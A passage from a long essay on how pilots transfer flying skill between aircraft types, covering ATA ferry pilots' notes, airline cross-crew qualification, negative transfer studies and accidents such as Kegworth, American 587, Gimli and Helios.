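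The RAF's *Hurricane IIA, IIB, IIC, IID and IV Pilot's Notes* (Air Ministry, 1943) show the kind of engine limits involved. The engine was limited to 3,000 revolutions per minute and a boost of +12 pounds per square inch at take-off, and to 2,850 and +9 for an hour's climb. For continuous running, the limit was 2,650, with a boost of +7 on a rich mixture and +4 on a weak one. Pilots could not discover such limits by feel without risking the engine.

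They could not safely discover some landing techniques either. J. A. V. Watson, the ATA's chief technical pilot, compiled the Ferry Pilots Notes. In August 1941, according to parts of his diary published by the ATA Museum, he tried a Lockheed Hudson, a twin-engined patrol bomber, on a 1,200-yard runway. He approached at 90 knots with 60° of flap and little power, aiming short of the runway. Then he added power to carry the aircraft over the boundary and put it down firmly on its main wheels, because he found it would not otherwise stay on the ground. He thought the Hudson "definitely dangerous" compared with types that flew faster and landed more slowly. Without someone like Watson, each newcomer would have had to learn this during a first landing.

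### The first flight

Pilots often studied the book in the back of the taxi aircraft that took them to the day's first job. They then sat in the cockpit of the aircraft they were to fly and found the levers and instruments. Diana Barnato Walker admitted she never tried to memorise everything. She learned the take-off, climb and cruise speeds, then read the landing details while circling her destination.

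Peggy Eveleigh did much the same on her first flight in a Barracuda, a naval bomber. Two naval officers going home on leave had persuaded her to take them to Scotland. As she circled the airfield where she planned to refuel, she checked the book for how much flap to use. She landed reasonably well, and her passengers later told her that seeing her read had worried them a little.

The cards gave speeds and limits, but Schrader mentions nothing on them like the gains in the KC-192's plug-in modules. Pilots worked out the equivalent for themselves after take-off.

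The notes also guarded against negative transfer, in which a habit learned on one aircraft causes errors in another. A powerful single-engined aircraft tends to swing to one side on take-off, and the pilot holds it straight with the rudder. Spitfires with Merlin engines swung left, but the Mark XII swung right because its Griffon engine turned the propeller the other way. Simanaitis (2016) quotes the RAF's notes for the Mark XII, which describe the controls as identical to those of earlier marks but instruct the pilot to trim the rudder fully left and open the throttle slowly. Pilots who waited to see the nose move could correct the swing in either aircraft, but those who had learned to apply right rudder in advance would have made it worse in the Mark XII, and nothing in the cockpit would have warned them. The ATA's Handling Notes included similar warnings, such as one about a strong change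 of trim when the flaps came down.

RAF Transport Command issued its own Ferry Pilots Notes, which the Canadian Warplane Heritage Museum's *Ferry Pilots Notes* describes as a memory aid for pilots who had already converted to the type. In the ATA, a similar book took the place of that conversion. The ATA suspended one pilot for a day in 1942 for losing his copy, according to his entry in the register, *Trevor-Williams, Patrick Morgan*.

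Pilots still needed to know an aircraft as well as have a card for it. In March 1941 Watson took off in an Oxford, a twin-engined trainer, and found that his airspeed indicator was dead because he and the mechanic had overlooked a rain cover on its pressure tube. He judged his approach speed of 85 by the angle of the nose and the feel and sound of the aircraft, and landed safely. He credited his familiarity with the Oxford. A pilot on a first flight could have read the approach speed from a card, but would not have known how the aircraft felt and sounded at that speed.

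### What the accident figures can show

Schrader reports about 1,200 serious accidents and 173 deaths for 309,011 deliveries, or one serious accident for every 258 aircraft. She also gives a delivery rate of 99.94 per cent. Subtracting the deaths from the deliveries gives the same rate, so it probably does not count the aircraft that failed to arrive.

Neither Schrader's totals nor the Maidenhead Heritage Centre's divide the accidents by class or by how often the pilot had flown the type, so they cannot show whether a pilot's first flight in a type was more dangerous than the tenth. The ATA did collect detailed information. *Method of Accident Investigation and Prevention Adopted by Air Transport Auxiliary* (1946) credits a small secretariat with compiling the data and a retired air vice-marshal with writing a manual for reporting accidents, forced landings and defects.

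The totals give a rough upper limit on the rate of serious accidents on first flights. If first flights made up one in twelve deliveries across the ATA, the highest share possible for Bergel, there were about 25,000 of them. Even if every serious accident had happened on a first flight, about 95 per cent of first flights would have ended without one. The real figure must be higher, since many accidents happened in training, in taxi aircraft or in familiar types. The share of first flights is a guess from one pilot's career, but it would have to be several times too high to change the result much.

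Schrader writes in *ATA Challenges: Navigation and Weather* (2026) that weather killed more ATA pilots than anything else. The Maidenhead Heritage Centre lists poor weather, mechanical failure and training accidents as the main causes. Without radios, pilots could not learn that the weather ahead had changed, and the ATA did not teach them to fly on instruments. The guidelines required a cloud base of at least 800 feet, but experienced pilots often took off to check the weather for themselves.

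On 15 March 1942, six people died in four crashes. According to the Commonwealth War Graves Commission (CWGC), three were in a Fairchild Argus that met bad weather and stalled onto a bungalow while returning to the ATA's headquarters at White Waltham. The ATA regularly used the Argus as a taxi aircraft, so unfamiliarity probably doesn't explain the crash. Patrick Trevor-Williams, the pilot who had lost his notes, died in January 1943 after continuing through fog in a Master, a single-engined trainer.

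Some ferry pilots died in accidents that had nothing to do with their own skill. In July 1944 an Oxford came out of cloud and struck the tail of Wilbur Acton's Anson, and the investigators blamed neither pilot. Anding died as a passenger in 1941, when a BOAC captain tried to take off in a Liberator from a runway that was too short.

Mechanical failures could severely test a pilot's adaptability. Watson's diary describes an American on his first solo flight in a Battle, a single-engined bomber, in March 1941. The hydraulics failed completely, leaving him with one wheel up, one down, and no flaps or brakes. He dropped a note to the people on the ground. He touched down too fast on his first attempt and went round again. On his second, he slid to a stop, damaging only a wing tip.

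Other accidents look more like the result of unfamiliarity. In July 1941 a pilot named Chang crossed the airfield boundary in a new Spitfire too fast and about 100 feet too high, skidded on wet grass and tipped onto the nose. In March 1944 a pilot on loan from the RAF stalled a Barracuda on approach, and one of its wheel legs collapsed. His entry, under *Seconded from RAF*, lists 190 hours of earlier experience on Moths, Oxfords and Wellingtons, and records the accident as his fault. A pilot with a poor feel for a new aircraft could make either mistake, but pilots also stall and overshoot in aircraft they know well.

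The causes of a crash can overlap. A pilot searching an unfamiliar cockpit for the flap lever has less attention for the cloud ahead, and an investigator might still attribute a resulting crash to weather.

### Easy flying at a high price

The aircraft had a lot in common. The same card format worked for everything from a trainer to a four-engined bomber, because nearly all of them had piston engines, with similar levers and similar faults. The pilot set the flaps, trim and engine directly, with no computer choosing between modes.

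Ferrying also used only a small part of what each aircraft could do. The Avro Heritage Museum's *ATA, Air Transport Auxiliary* notes that pilots flew in daylight and always in sight of the ground. They cruised at gentle engine settings, and the ATA forbade aerobatics and flying blind. Their success at ferrying is little evidence of whether they could have fought in an unfamiliar aircraft or landed it at night.

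Pilots were also selected through promotion, since only those who had done well in the simpler classes moved up to the complex ones. Just eleven women flew four-engined bombers. The Class 5 record therefore comes from pilots who had already shown that they could change aircraft successfully.

The ATA also accepted losses that would be intolerable in peacetime. The 173 deaths amount to about one in eight of the people who flew for it. Its recorded 415,000 flying hours seem to exclude training and taxi flights, since otherwise the average delivery would have lasted only about 17 minutes. With those flights included, the total is about 745,000 hours, which gives a rate of 0.23 deaths per thousand hours. PBS's *Fly Girls* gives 0.060 fatal accidents per thousand hours for the Women Airforce Service Pilots, who flew for the US Army Air Forces, and 0.062 for male pilots. One crash could kill several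 people, so part of the gap comes from counting deaths rather than accidents. British weather and the lack of radios probably account for much of the rest.

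## Airline pilots who move between types, and the habits they bring

A ferry pilot who had qualified on the Blenheim could deliver a Mosquito with only a book of cards for help. An airline pilot who moves from the Airbus A330 to the smaller A320 must take a course, practise in a full flight simulator and pass a test, even though Airbus gave the two aircraft similar cockpits. Regulators assume that skill on one large aircraft does not carry over safely to another until someone has identified the differences and trained the pilot in them.

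### How regulators grade the differences

In the United States, an FAA board compares two aircraft system by system and manoeuvre by manoeuvre. It records whether each difference affects handling or procedures, then sets the minimum training needed to cover it. The draft seventh revision of the FAA's *Flight Standardization Board Report* on the A320 family uses five levels of training.

| Level | Least training the FAA accepts | Kind of difference |
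|---|---|---|
| A | Reading a bulletin or manual revision | Obvious once pointed out, and harmless if the pilot forgets it |
| B | A lecture, video or computer lesson | Systems that work in similar ways but need explaining |
| C | Practice on a systems trainer | Single systems or procedures that the pilot must master |
| D | Practice in a device that simulates manoeuvres in real time | Skills that depend on one another |
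| E | A high-fidelity full flight simulator or the aircraft itself | Usually a significant difference in handling |

A similar scale covers the check after the training, and the item with the highest level sets the grade for the whole pair. Moving from the A320 to the A318, A319 or standard A321 is rated B/A, which means level B training and no check. The pilot has to learn the differences in doors and engine displays and, for the A321, in fuel tanks. The FAA initially gave the change from the previous Boeing 737 to the 737 MAX a level B grade too. Moving from the A330 to the A320 is rated E/E.

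According to a white paper on cross-crew qualification by IATA, the airlines' trade association, at level E a pilot needs a new type rating in both Europe and the United States. At lower levels, European regulators put both aircraft under one licence endorsement. The FAA does so only if the aircraft share a type certificate, and otherwise issues separate ratings that it calls common.

Whether two aircraft share a type rating is therefore a poor measure of how hard it is to move between them. The FAA's draft *Flight Standardization Board Report* on the Boeing 767 grades the move from older 767s to the 767-400ER at D/C, even though they share a rating. That is more demanding than the B/B it gives the move from the 757 to most 767s, which have separate ratings.

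Pilots who fly two types also have to stay in practice on both. Every 90 days, a pilot who flies the A320 and the A330 must make three take-offs, in either aircraft, and three landings, including at least one by hand in each. Landing practice transfers less well than take-off practice, partly because the windows and the position of the pilot's eyes relative to the wheels differ, so the right moment to raise the nose before touchdown looks different in each aircraft.

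### Why courses between similar cockpits are short

Airbus' *Common cockpit layout* (2023) gives course lengths for pilots who already fly another Airbus. The nine-day figure below comes from BAA Training's *Airbus Cross-Crew Qualification course*, which covers the A320 and A330. The full-course figure of about 23 days is calculated from aviationnews.eu's *The Common Type Rating is approved for A350 XWB and A330*, which reports that the eight-day course from the A330 to the A350 cuts training time by 65 per cent.

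| Move | Days of training |
|---|---|
| A330 to A380 | 7 |
| A330 to A350 | 8 |
| Between A320 and A330 | 9 |
| A320 to A350 | 11 |
| A340 to A350 | 11 |
| A350 without credit for an earlier Airbus | About 23 |

Simaero's *A Pilot’s Guide to Airbus A350 Training* describes a ten-day course for pilots moving from the A330 to the A350. BAA Training's course lasts nine days and includes 44 hours of work, with 24 hours of computer lessons and 12 in a full flight simulator. Applicants need at least three months and 150 hours on their first type. IATA puts the saving from such courses at 40 to 90 per cent.

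Earlier experience shortens a pilot's training on a new aircraft only if it was on a similar one. Airbus (2016) wrote that an A320 pilot needs only five simulator sessions to qualify on the A380, while a pilot who has never flown a fly-by-wire Airbus needs more. A captain with twenty years' experience only on Boeings would therefore take the longer course. The make of the last aircraft would matter much less if pilots simply generalised from everything they had flown.

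Another major reason the courses are short is that engineers adapted the automatic controls to each type. An A380 can weigh about seven times as much as an A320 at take-off, but both are fly-by-wire, and the engineers tuned the computers separately for each airframe so that the same stick movement produces a similar response. An Airbus pilot therefore doesn't have to find the right gain by feel after take-off, as an ATA pilot did.

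### Flying two types in the same month

Some airlines have their pilots fly two or more aircraft types in the same period, a practice called mixed-fleet flying, which lets them cover their flights with fewer reserve crews. IATA's white paper, which draws on Airbus material, calls the practice safe and practical. The International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) opposes it, and its *Mixed Fleet Flying* (2015) argues that differences in handling, layout and procedures make it very hard to keep pilots highly competent. Both organisations have members with a stake in the practice, since IATA represents airlines and IFALPA represents pilots.

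In the early years of cross-crew qualification, Boeing's view was that no evidence linked any serious accident to pilots moving between types, as Learmount and Phelan reported in *Is cross-crew qualification delivering its promises?* But investigators would have struggled to find such a link, because an old habit leaves no trace in the wreckage and the pilot may not be aware of it.

Beth Lyall and Christopher Wickens looked for the effect directly. PRISM Solutions' *Risks Associated With Pilots Flying Dissimilar Aircraft* (2014) reproduces their reasoning and conclusions. Their pilots flew one type exclusively for six months, with no refresher training on the other, before flying the other again. That is about twice the gap allowed by approved programmes, which typically let a pilot go almost three months without flying one of the types.

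The researchers compared the two aircraft to find tasks where old habits seemed most likely to interfere, such as missed approaches and engine failures, and tested a selection of them. They also used a looser threshold for statistical significance than is conventional, because the usual one would have hidden many of the effects. Even so, recent flying in one type harmed performance in the other on only a small proportion of the tasks, though the proportion was larger after a longer gap. They concluded that mixed-fleet flying was quite feasible with these two types, both from the same manufacturer.

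The errors arose partly because the two aircraft had different procedures for an engine failure during take-off, which led to different procedures for a missed approach, even with both engines running. Pilots also confused the limits for crosswinds, for take-offs in icing conditions and for the height at which to disconnect the autopilot. Lyall and Wickens recommended using the same procedures and limits for both aircraft, which they expected to remove most of the variation they had seen in the manoeuvres.

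On balance, their results support the idea that pilots adapt, at least between closely related aircraft on which they have already trained. Most of the errors involved the rules for using each aircraft rather than its handling. In *Analysis Methods for Determining the Safety Consequences of Mixed-Fleet Flying*, Lyall and New (2005) used a similar approach to study the Boeing 767-400 and 777. They separated the differences that might have critical effects, which they examined in a longitudinal study, from minor ones that procedures and training could handle.

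Mixed-fleet flying can also weaken a pilot's sense of what is normal. In March 2009, an Emirates first officer preparing an Airbus A340 for take-off from Melbourne typed a weight of 262.9 tonnes into a laptop instead of 362.9. The laptop calculated speeds and engine power for an aircraft 100 tonnes lighter. The crew missed the error in several checks, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway before lifting off, hitting a light and several antennas.

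The Australian investigators found that crews often cannot tell whether take-off figures are reasonable, and that flying a mixed fleet appears to make this worse. A speed that suits one variant may be wrong for another, so pilots who fly several variants need a separate rule of thumb for each. A pilot who had flown only one variant might have been more likely to notice that the result of the first officer's typing error looked wrong, although the error itself did not come from a habit learned on another aircraft.

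### What instructors have seen

Experiments on negative transfer are scarce. In *Factors Related to Negative Transfer of Training in Safety-Critical Professions* (2025), Pennings, Landman and Groen found only about a dozen studies of it in the recent literature, most in laboratory settings unlike airline pilot training. They quote the psychologists Singley and Anderson, who had earlier written that anecdotes of negative transfer are very common but convincing experimental evidence is rare.

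The researchers therefore interviewed ten training experts, seven from commercial aviation and one each from military aviation, shipping and medicine. All had been instructors for more than fifteen years, and those from aviation had more than 10,000 flying hours. In interviews lasting about an hour and a half, the researchers asked for examples of negative transfer and its possible causes. They then sent their notes back to the experts to check, and sorted the answers using an established framework for how training carries over to work.

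Instructors often drill pilots by simulating an engine failure just before V1, the speed above which a pilot should continue a take-off. The pilot has to abort within about a second, and practises until the response is automatic. According to one expert, 90 per cent of pilots also aborted when a tyre burst in real life. A burst tyre can halve the braking, so an aircraft that aborts may run off the end of the runway.

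Another expert had learned a trick in a Boeing 737-900 simulator. If a pilot raised the nose too late on landing, touching down with some power on avoided a hard impact. The landing looked good in the simulator, which reinforced the trick. The expert later learned that if the real aircraft bounced with the power above a certain limit, the system would retract the spoilers, the panels that reduce lift after touchdown, and the aircraft would start flying again.

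Two of the experts advised against using small aircraft to train airline pilots, because handling habits learned in a light aircraft may be wrong for a large one. The ATA did use small aircraft for training, but its pilots had time to get used to each class, while an airline pilot may go from a light aircraft to a jet in a few months.

The experts recommended extra practice to unlearn old habits and thorough training on how the details of emergency procedures differ between types. They wanted instructors to know the limits of their simulators and to judge how a pilot reached a result as well as the result itself. They also criticised rushed sessions. In one, an instructor approved a pilot's choice of a safe airport but, to save time, asked for a landing on a small mountain strip instead.

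Some of this advice conflicts. The experts wanted basic skills to be automatic, so that pilots could use them under stress, but they also said that automatic skills are most likely to resurface in the wrong aircraft. Varied training does not fully resolve the conflict. Pennings and colleagues cite an experiment in which both too little and too much variety could produce negative transfer.

Interviews with ten experts from the researchers' own professional network cannot show how often any of this happens, and the experts acknowledged that airlines rarely measure the effects of their training. Instructors also remember striking failures better than the thousands of times an old habit worked. The interviews are more useful for identifying which kinds of error to look for.

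### Kegworth

On 8 January 1989, a British Midland Boeing 737-400 was climbing towards Belfast when part of a fan blade broke off in its left engine. The aircraft shuddered, and the pilots smelled burning. The commander asked which engine was causing the trouble, and the first officer answered, "It's the le... it's the right one." About 19 seconds after the vibration began, the commander ordered him to throttle back the right engine. This account is from the investigator's *Report on the accident to Boeing 737-400 G-OBME near Kegworth, Leicestershire* (Trimble, 1990).

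The shuddering stopped almost at once, which persuaded both pilots that they had chosen correctly, and they shut down the right engine, which had been running normally. About nineteen minutes after the first vibration, the left engine lost power 2.4 nautical miles from the runway at East Midlands Airport. The aircraft hit a motorway embankment, and 47 of the 126 people aboard died.

The commander later said he had suspected the right engine because he thought the smoke was coming forward from the passenger cabin. From what he understood of the air-conditioning system, that pointed to the right engine, though the engine instruments had given him no clear indication. The smoke was coming from the damaged left engine. According to the accident findings republished by the FAA (2022), its fan blades were rubbing against the seals around them, and the smoke entered the air conditioning.

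The findings also help explain the false confirmation. The left engine surged repeatedly until the crew disengaged the autothrottle, the system that sets engine power automatically, just before closing the right throttle. The left engine began to settle about three seconds later, while the right one was running down, so the pilots' choice of engine seemed to have caused the improvement.

People often blame the crash on the pilots' knowledge of earlier 737s, in which the right engine supplied the air for the passenger cabin. Some of the evidence supports this. The commander had 763 hours on 737s but only 23 on the 400, and the first officer had 192 hours on 737s and 53 on the 400. Both had trained on the 737-300 before qualifying on the 400 in October 1988. But the commander had also spent thirteen years as a captain on Viscounts, F27s and DC-9s, and could have formed his idea of the air conditioning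 on any of them.

Trimble's synopsis lists five contributing factors, none of which mentions an earlier variant. The combination of vibration, noise and smell was outside the pilots' training. They reacted hastily and contrary to that training, and they did not take in the engine indications. The shuddering stopped, which misled them, and nobody told them about flames from the left engine. A mistaken belief about the aircraft clearly affected the decision, but its source is uncertain.

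The instruments may have contributed in a similar way. The 737-400 had a new electronic engine display with lights that moved like the old pointers. Engine vibration appeared on a smaller secondary panel with no warning light, where the left engine's reading stayed at maximum for at least three minutes. Older vibration monitors had often given false readings, and the new one filtered out many of them. A pilot who had learned to distrust the old gauge would have had reason to ignore the new one, though Trimble does not list this among the factors.

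The investigators recommended warning pilots that engine vibration could bring smoke into the cabin and flight deck through the air conditioning. The recommendation, which the FAA republished, covered the 737-300 as well as the newer 737-400, so the danger applied to both.

### American Airlines Flight 587

On 12 November 2001, an Airbus A300-600 took off from New York for Santo Domingo and met the turbulent wake of the aircraft ahead. The first officer pushed the rudder pedals hard in alternating directions, and the resulting air loads broke off the vertical stabiliser, the upright fin at the tail. All 260 people aboard died. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its official report, *In-Flight Separation of Vertical Stabilizer*, in 2004. According to a summary in Claims Journal (2004), the Board concluded that the pedal movements were "unnecessary and excessive", and that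 the design of the rudder system and parts of the airline's training contributed.

The airline taught its pilots to recover from upsets, in which an aircraft reaches a dangerous attitude. In one simulator exercise, wake turbulence caused the upset and the simulator inhibited the flight controls. A pilot who tries a normal correction there and gets little response learns to push harder. In passages that Pennings and colleagues quote, the NTSB called the scenario unrealistic and warned that pilots could learn to associate wake turbulence with aggressive recovery techniques that might work in the simulator but be dangerous in the air.

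The A300-600's rudder made a strong response more dangerous. As airspeed rises, the system restricts the rudder by reducing how far the pedals can travel. At climbing speed, a short, light push was enough to command all the rudder available. In autopilot terms, the pedals had a high gain at high speed. Airline pilots seldom use much rudder at that speed, so they have few chances to learn how sensitive it is.

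Reversing the pedals added to the load on the fin. Full rudder swings the aircraft sideways, so the air strikes the fin at an angle. If the pilot then pushes the opposite pedal, the force from the deflected rudder adds to the force from the sideways motion. The violent swings could also have looked like more turbulence, which would have encouraged another correction.

The training's share of the blame is disputed. Learmount, in *Accident investigation needs an atmosphere of calm to be effective*, describes considerable outside pressure on the NTSB and quotes an objection that playing down the training programme would also play down its part in the pilot's actions. The NTSB says only that the exercise "could have" caused the first officer to respond as he did. If his response was a habit, it came from a simulator rather than from another aircraft type, but pilots can learn the same kind of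 wrong habit from a simulator whose controls respond differently from the aircraft's.

### When transfer turns negative

Pennings and colleagues reviewed studies that distinguish between how alike two tasks look and how alike they are in structure, meaning their rules, goals and controls. Old skill usually helps if both match. If neither matches, it may not carry over at all, but the pilot can see there is something new to learn. Negative transfer, where old skill makes performance worse, is most likely when two tasks look alike but call for different actions, because the familiar sight prompts the old response.

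Aviation Week's *The Challenges Of Staying Qualified In Two Aircraft* describes a fleet of six business jets whose displays differed. On a standard display, a pointer on the right shows whether the aircraft is above or below the glideslope, the radio beam that leads down to the runway. Five of the six jets had that pointer on the left, and in four of those five, a pointer on the right showed whether the aircraft was too fast or too slow. A pilot used to the standard layout could see the right-hand pointer centred and believe the aircraft was on the beam, when the pointer showed only that it was at the correct speed.

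Differences in how automation behaves can mislead pilots just as differences in layout can. In 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 crashed at San Francisco after a low and slow approach. The captain had nearly 10,000 hours on other aircraft, but had spent roughly the previous decade on the A320 and was still training on the 777. According to a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by PRISM Solutions, Boeing and Airbus autothrottles work very differently, and investigators were examining whether his transition training had contributed to the crash. A pilot who expects the new autothrottle to behave like the old one may not notice when it stops controlling the speed.

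In the tracking experiments, people usually recovered from a change in the controls within seconds because they could see the error on the screen. Many of the habits in these accidents and anecdotes cause errors that are not immediately visible. A pilot who aborts a takeoff after a tyre burst may discover the mistake only near the end of the runway. At Kegworth, the first sign the pilots noticed led them to believe they were right. Stress makes this worse, because pilots fall back on old habits when something unexpected happens and have less time to check them.

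Making two cockpits more alike therefore helps with every task that is the same in both, which is most of them, but it also makes the remaining differences harder to notice. Lyall and Wickens' solution was to use the same procedure in both aircraft where possible. Where the aircraft require different actions, pilots have to practise those differences specifically, even if they already fly both well.

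## Pilots who took over aircraft they were not trained to fly

Someone who takes over from an unconscious pilot cannot take a conversion course first and has little time to read a manual. These emergencies are the most direct evidence that flying skill carries over to an unfamiliar aircraft. But in the best-known successes, other people supplied much of what the person at the controls lacked. Three American cases show how much that help varied.

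| | King Air B200, 2009 | Boeing 737, 2013 | Cessna Caravan, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stepped in | The owner, licensed for single-engine aircraft | A B-1B bomber pilot | A passenger with no licence |
| What they knew | Basic control, landing, the radio | Radio work, checklists, flying in a crew | Roughly how an aeroplane flies |
| What was new | Two turboprop engines, the autopilot, the right speeds | The 737 and the airline's procedures | Nearly everything in the cockpit |
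| Who helped | Controllers and a King Air pilot on the ground | The 737's own first officer, who flew | Controllers, one of them a flight instructor |
| Autopilot | Worked, but the owner flew by hand | Worked; the first officer flew the last 500 feet by hand | The FAA's account does not mention one |
| Weather | Clear at the airport, almost no wind | The Air Force's account does not describe it | Clear enough to follow the coast |

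### Flying by hand with someone else's numbers

On 12 April 2009, a twin-turboprop King Air left Marco Island, Florida, for Jackson, Mississippi. Within minutes its pilot, Joe Cabuk, lost consciousness from an abnormal heart rhythm, and he later died. Doug White, whose company owned the aircraft, was sitting beside him. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report*, White had a private licence for single-engine aeroplanes and no instrument rating.

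Cabuk did not answer a clearance to climb to 14,000 feet. About 20 seconds later, White declared an emergency and asked for someone who knew the aircraft. The plane kept climbing to about 17,300 feet. According to AVweb's *More ATC Tapes Released In Private Pilot King Air Incident*, Lisa Grimm, a Miami controller who was also a commercial pilot, helped White disengage the autopilot and level off.

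When White switched the autopilot back on, it turned the aircraft north because Cabuk had programmed it to fly to Jackson, the Indianapolis Recorder reported. The autopilot was working properly, but it was no use for reaching Fort Myers unless someone aboard could reprogram it, so White flew the rest of the way by hand.

Meanwhile Dan Favio, a controller at Fort Myers, had reached Kari Sorenson, a King Air pilot in Connecticut. Sorenson used his checklists, manuals and cockpit diagrams to give instructions, which Favio relayed. Controllers told White how to set the landing gear, flaps and power levers and what speeds to fly. They lined him up with a 12,000-foot runway from 15 miles away. Flying magazine reported that White had taken over above a layer of cloud, which could have been dangerous for a pilot with no instrument rating. But the sky at Fort Myers was clear, with 10 miles of visibility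 and a 3-knot wind.

White already knew how to hold an attitude and a heading, judge a landing from the view ahead, and talk on the radio. Sorenson's figures served the same purpose as an ATA pilot's cards, although an ATA pilot had the cards before take-off and had qualified on a similar aircraft.

Darren Harrison had far less knowledge to draw on. On 10 May 2022 he was a passenger in a Cessna Caravan, a single-engine turboprop, flying from the Bahamas to Florida. Flightradar24's *Passenger safely lands aircraft after pilot incapacitated* reports that the pilot slumped onto the controls and the aircraft went into a steep, turning dive. Harrison reached over the pilot and eased the aircraft out of the dive. Plane & Pilot's *Passenger Turned Pilot Miracle Explained* says that he avoided pulling back hard because he feared it would tear the wings off. This knowledge may have saved everyone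 aboard before any controller could help.

In the FAA podcast *Miracle in the Air*, the controllers describe what happened next. Chip Flores, in the tower at Fort Pierce, told Harrison to keep the wings level and start descending, and gave him few other instructions. Harrison did not know how to change radio frequency, so controllers at Palm Beach used emergency radios to reach him on Fort Pierce's frequency. A Palm Beach manager printed two pictures of Caravan cockpits, one with dials and one with screens, for Robert Morgan, a controller who also taught flying. Morgan had about 1,200 flying hours but none in a Caravan, according to the business aviation association NBAA (2022), which gave him an award.

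Harrison could see his altitude but not his speed, until another passenger pointed to the right instrument. When he lowered the flaps, he had trouble controlling the aircraft, so Morgan told him to raise them. Landing without flaps uses more runway, but Morgan had sent him to the longest runway in the area. At about 300 feet the aircraft dropped off the radar screen. Morgan then explained that the runway would seem to widen as Harrison got close, and that he should slowly reduce power, look towards the far end and pull back. Video shows a bumpy but safe landing, according to NPR's *A passenger makes an emergency airplane landing in Florida* (2022).

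Part of the adaptation to an unfamiliar type took place on the ground, where Morgan, an experienced pilot, generalised from other aircraft to instruct the novice at the controls. He said he was "99 percent sure" that the Caravan's brakes worked like those he knew, by pressing the tops of the rudder pedals, and he was right. Plane & Pilot could not say whether he knew or guessed that a Caravan can land without flaps.

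Harrison himself mostly steered, slowed down and followed instructions. The Caravan was also easier to handle than the King Air would have been, because it has one engine and landing gear that stays down.

### The bomber pilot who did not fly

United Airlines Flight 1637 is weaker evidence than it sounds. On 30 December 2013, Mark Gongol, a US Air Force captain who flew the B-1B bomber, was a passenger on a Boeing 737 out of Des Moines when the airline captain fell ill. According to Jacob Morgan's *AF pilot helps in airline emergency*, when Gongol reached the cockpit, the first officer asked whether he was a pilot and what he flew, then told him to close the door and sit down.

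The first officer already knew how to fly a 737. She gave Gongol the radios and asked him to back her up on the checklists and watch for anything going wrong. He was used to command, but he decided it was safest to support her and keep the flight as normal as possible. They talked through cabin pressure, the approach and the autopilot programming, and she flew the landing by hand from about 500 feet.

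The hardest part for the qualified 737 pilot came after touchdown, when she had to move to the captain's seat to taxi, which she had never done in a 737. She had also never been to the airport, Omaha. Gongol, the visiting pilot, had landed there during his pilot training, so the most specific knowledge he brought was about the airport.

Gongol's ability to work in a crew transferred to the 737. The flight does not show whether a bomber pilot could land a 737, because he did not have to try. Pilots divided the work in the same way on Southwest Airlines Flight 6013, out of Las Vegas. KSL NewsRadio's *Off-duty pilot on Southwest flight steps in after pilot’s medical emergency* reports that a pilot from another airline handled the radio while the remaining Southwest pilot flew.

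### A gliding technique in a Boeing 767

Robert Pearson was familiar with the Boeing 767, but not with flying it without engine power, when he landed one at Gimli, Manitoba, on 23 July 1983. His Air Canada flight to Edmonton had run out of fuel. *Final Report of the Board of Inquiry* (Lockwood, 1985) describes how the electronic displays went blank when the engines stopped, leaving a compass, an artificial horizon, an airspeed indicator and an altimeter. The flaps and slats, which would have helped to control speed and rate of descent, no longer worked. Pearson could still steer, unlike the crew of United Airlines Flight 232 six years later, but he had only one chance to land on a 7,200-foot runway.

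Pearson also flew gliders. He and his first officer, Maurice Quintal, discussed using a sideslip, a technique glider pilots use in which the pilot banks one way and applies rudder the other way. Air then strikes the side of the fuselage, and the extra drag lets the aircraft descend steeply without picking up speed. The article *Gimli Glider* reports that the airspeed indicator read wrongly during the manoeuvre because the aircraft was not pointing in the direction it was travelling. Pearson had to rely on judgement, and he touched down within 800 feet of the start of the runway.

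A sideslip works for the same aerodynamic reason in a glider and an airliner, so Pearson could use the gliding technique in an airliner. But its success in gliders did not guarantee that an airliner would withstand it. Repeated rudder reversals during the climb broke the fin off American Airlines Flight 587, whereas Pearson held a steady slip at approach speed.

The same flight had run out of fuel partly because of negative transfer. Air Canada measured fuel in pounds on its older aircraft, and the new 767s were its first to use kilograms. The fuel gauges were not working, so pilots and ground staff measured the volume in the tanks and multiplied it by 1.77. That factor converts litres to pounds and had been right for years on the older aircraft, but the factor for kilograms is about 0.8. They made the same mistake in Montreal and Ottawa, and neither result looked odd enough to stop them,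 so the aircraft left with about half the fuel they thought it had.

### A licensed pilot who reached the controls too late

On 14 August 2005 a Helios Airways Boeing 737 took off from Larnaca, Cyprus, for Athens, and its cabin failed to pressurise properly. *Aircraft Accident Report* (2006), by the Greek accident investigation board (AAIASB), found that a horn warned the pilots as the aircraft climbed through about 12,000 feet, but the captain reported a warning about the take-off settings instead. He had 5,500 hours in command of 737s, so unfamiliarity with the type does not explain the mistake. Lack of oxygen may have begun to affect his thinking, and both pilots later lost consciousness.

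The aircraft levelled off at 34,000 feet and followed its programmed route to Athens. It flew over the airport at the same height, then flew a holding pattern for more than an hour. At about 08:49 the pilot of a Greek fighter saw a man enter the cockpit and sit in the captain's seat. The investigators concluded that he was a 25-year-old cabin attendant who held a British commercial pilot's licence with an instrument rating.

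The left engine ran out of fuel at 08:49:50 and the right one ten minutes later. The aircraft hit a hillside at 09:03:32, killing all 121 people aboard. The attendant had called "Mayday" several times, but the radio did not transmit his voice and only the cockpit voice recorder picked it up. He seems to have tried to level the aircraft just before impact.

On paper, the attendant was better qualified than White, who had neither a commercial licence nor an instrument rating. But White had two working engines, air he could breathe, someone talking to him and most of an hour. The investigators believed that nobody with the attendant's background could have gained control of the 737 under such stress, while probably short of oxygen and with one engine already stopped. They could not test what he would have done with fuel and a working radio link, so the crash does not show whether his skill would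 have transferred to the 737.

It is also unclear why he took so long. The passengers' oxygen masks had dropped more than two and a half hours earlier and supplied about 12 minutes of oxygen. Investigators found three of the four portable oxygen bottles with their valves open. Under the airline's procedures, cabin crew were to put on masks and stay seated, expecting the pilots to descend. The procedures did not cover an aircraft that kept climbing.

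The autopilot had kept the 737 stable all that time while the pilots were unconscious. But it did not have emergency Autoland, which can choose an airport and land a suitably equipped aircraft, so it could only continue the programmed flight.

### Trials in simulators

Simulator trials include failures as well as successes. In *The Effectiveness of a Pinch Hitter Video*, Auer tested thirteen university students with no flight training. Some first watched a 45-minute video made for passengers who might have to take over. Each student then sat beside a pilot in a simulated light aircraft. The aircraft was close to the airport and at most slightly over 2,500 feet above the ground when the pilot announced a heart attack and gave no further help.

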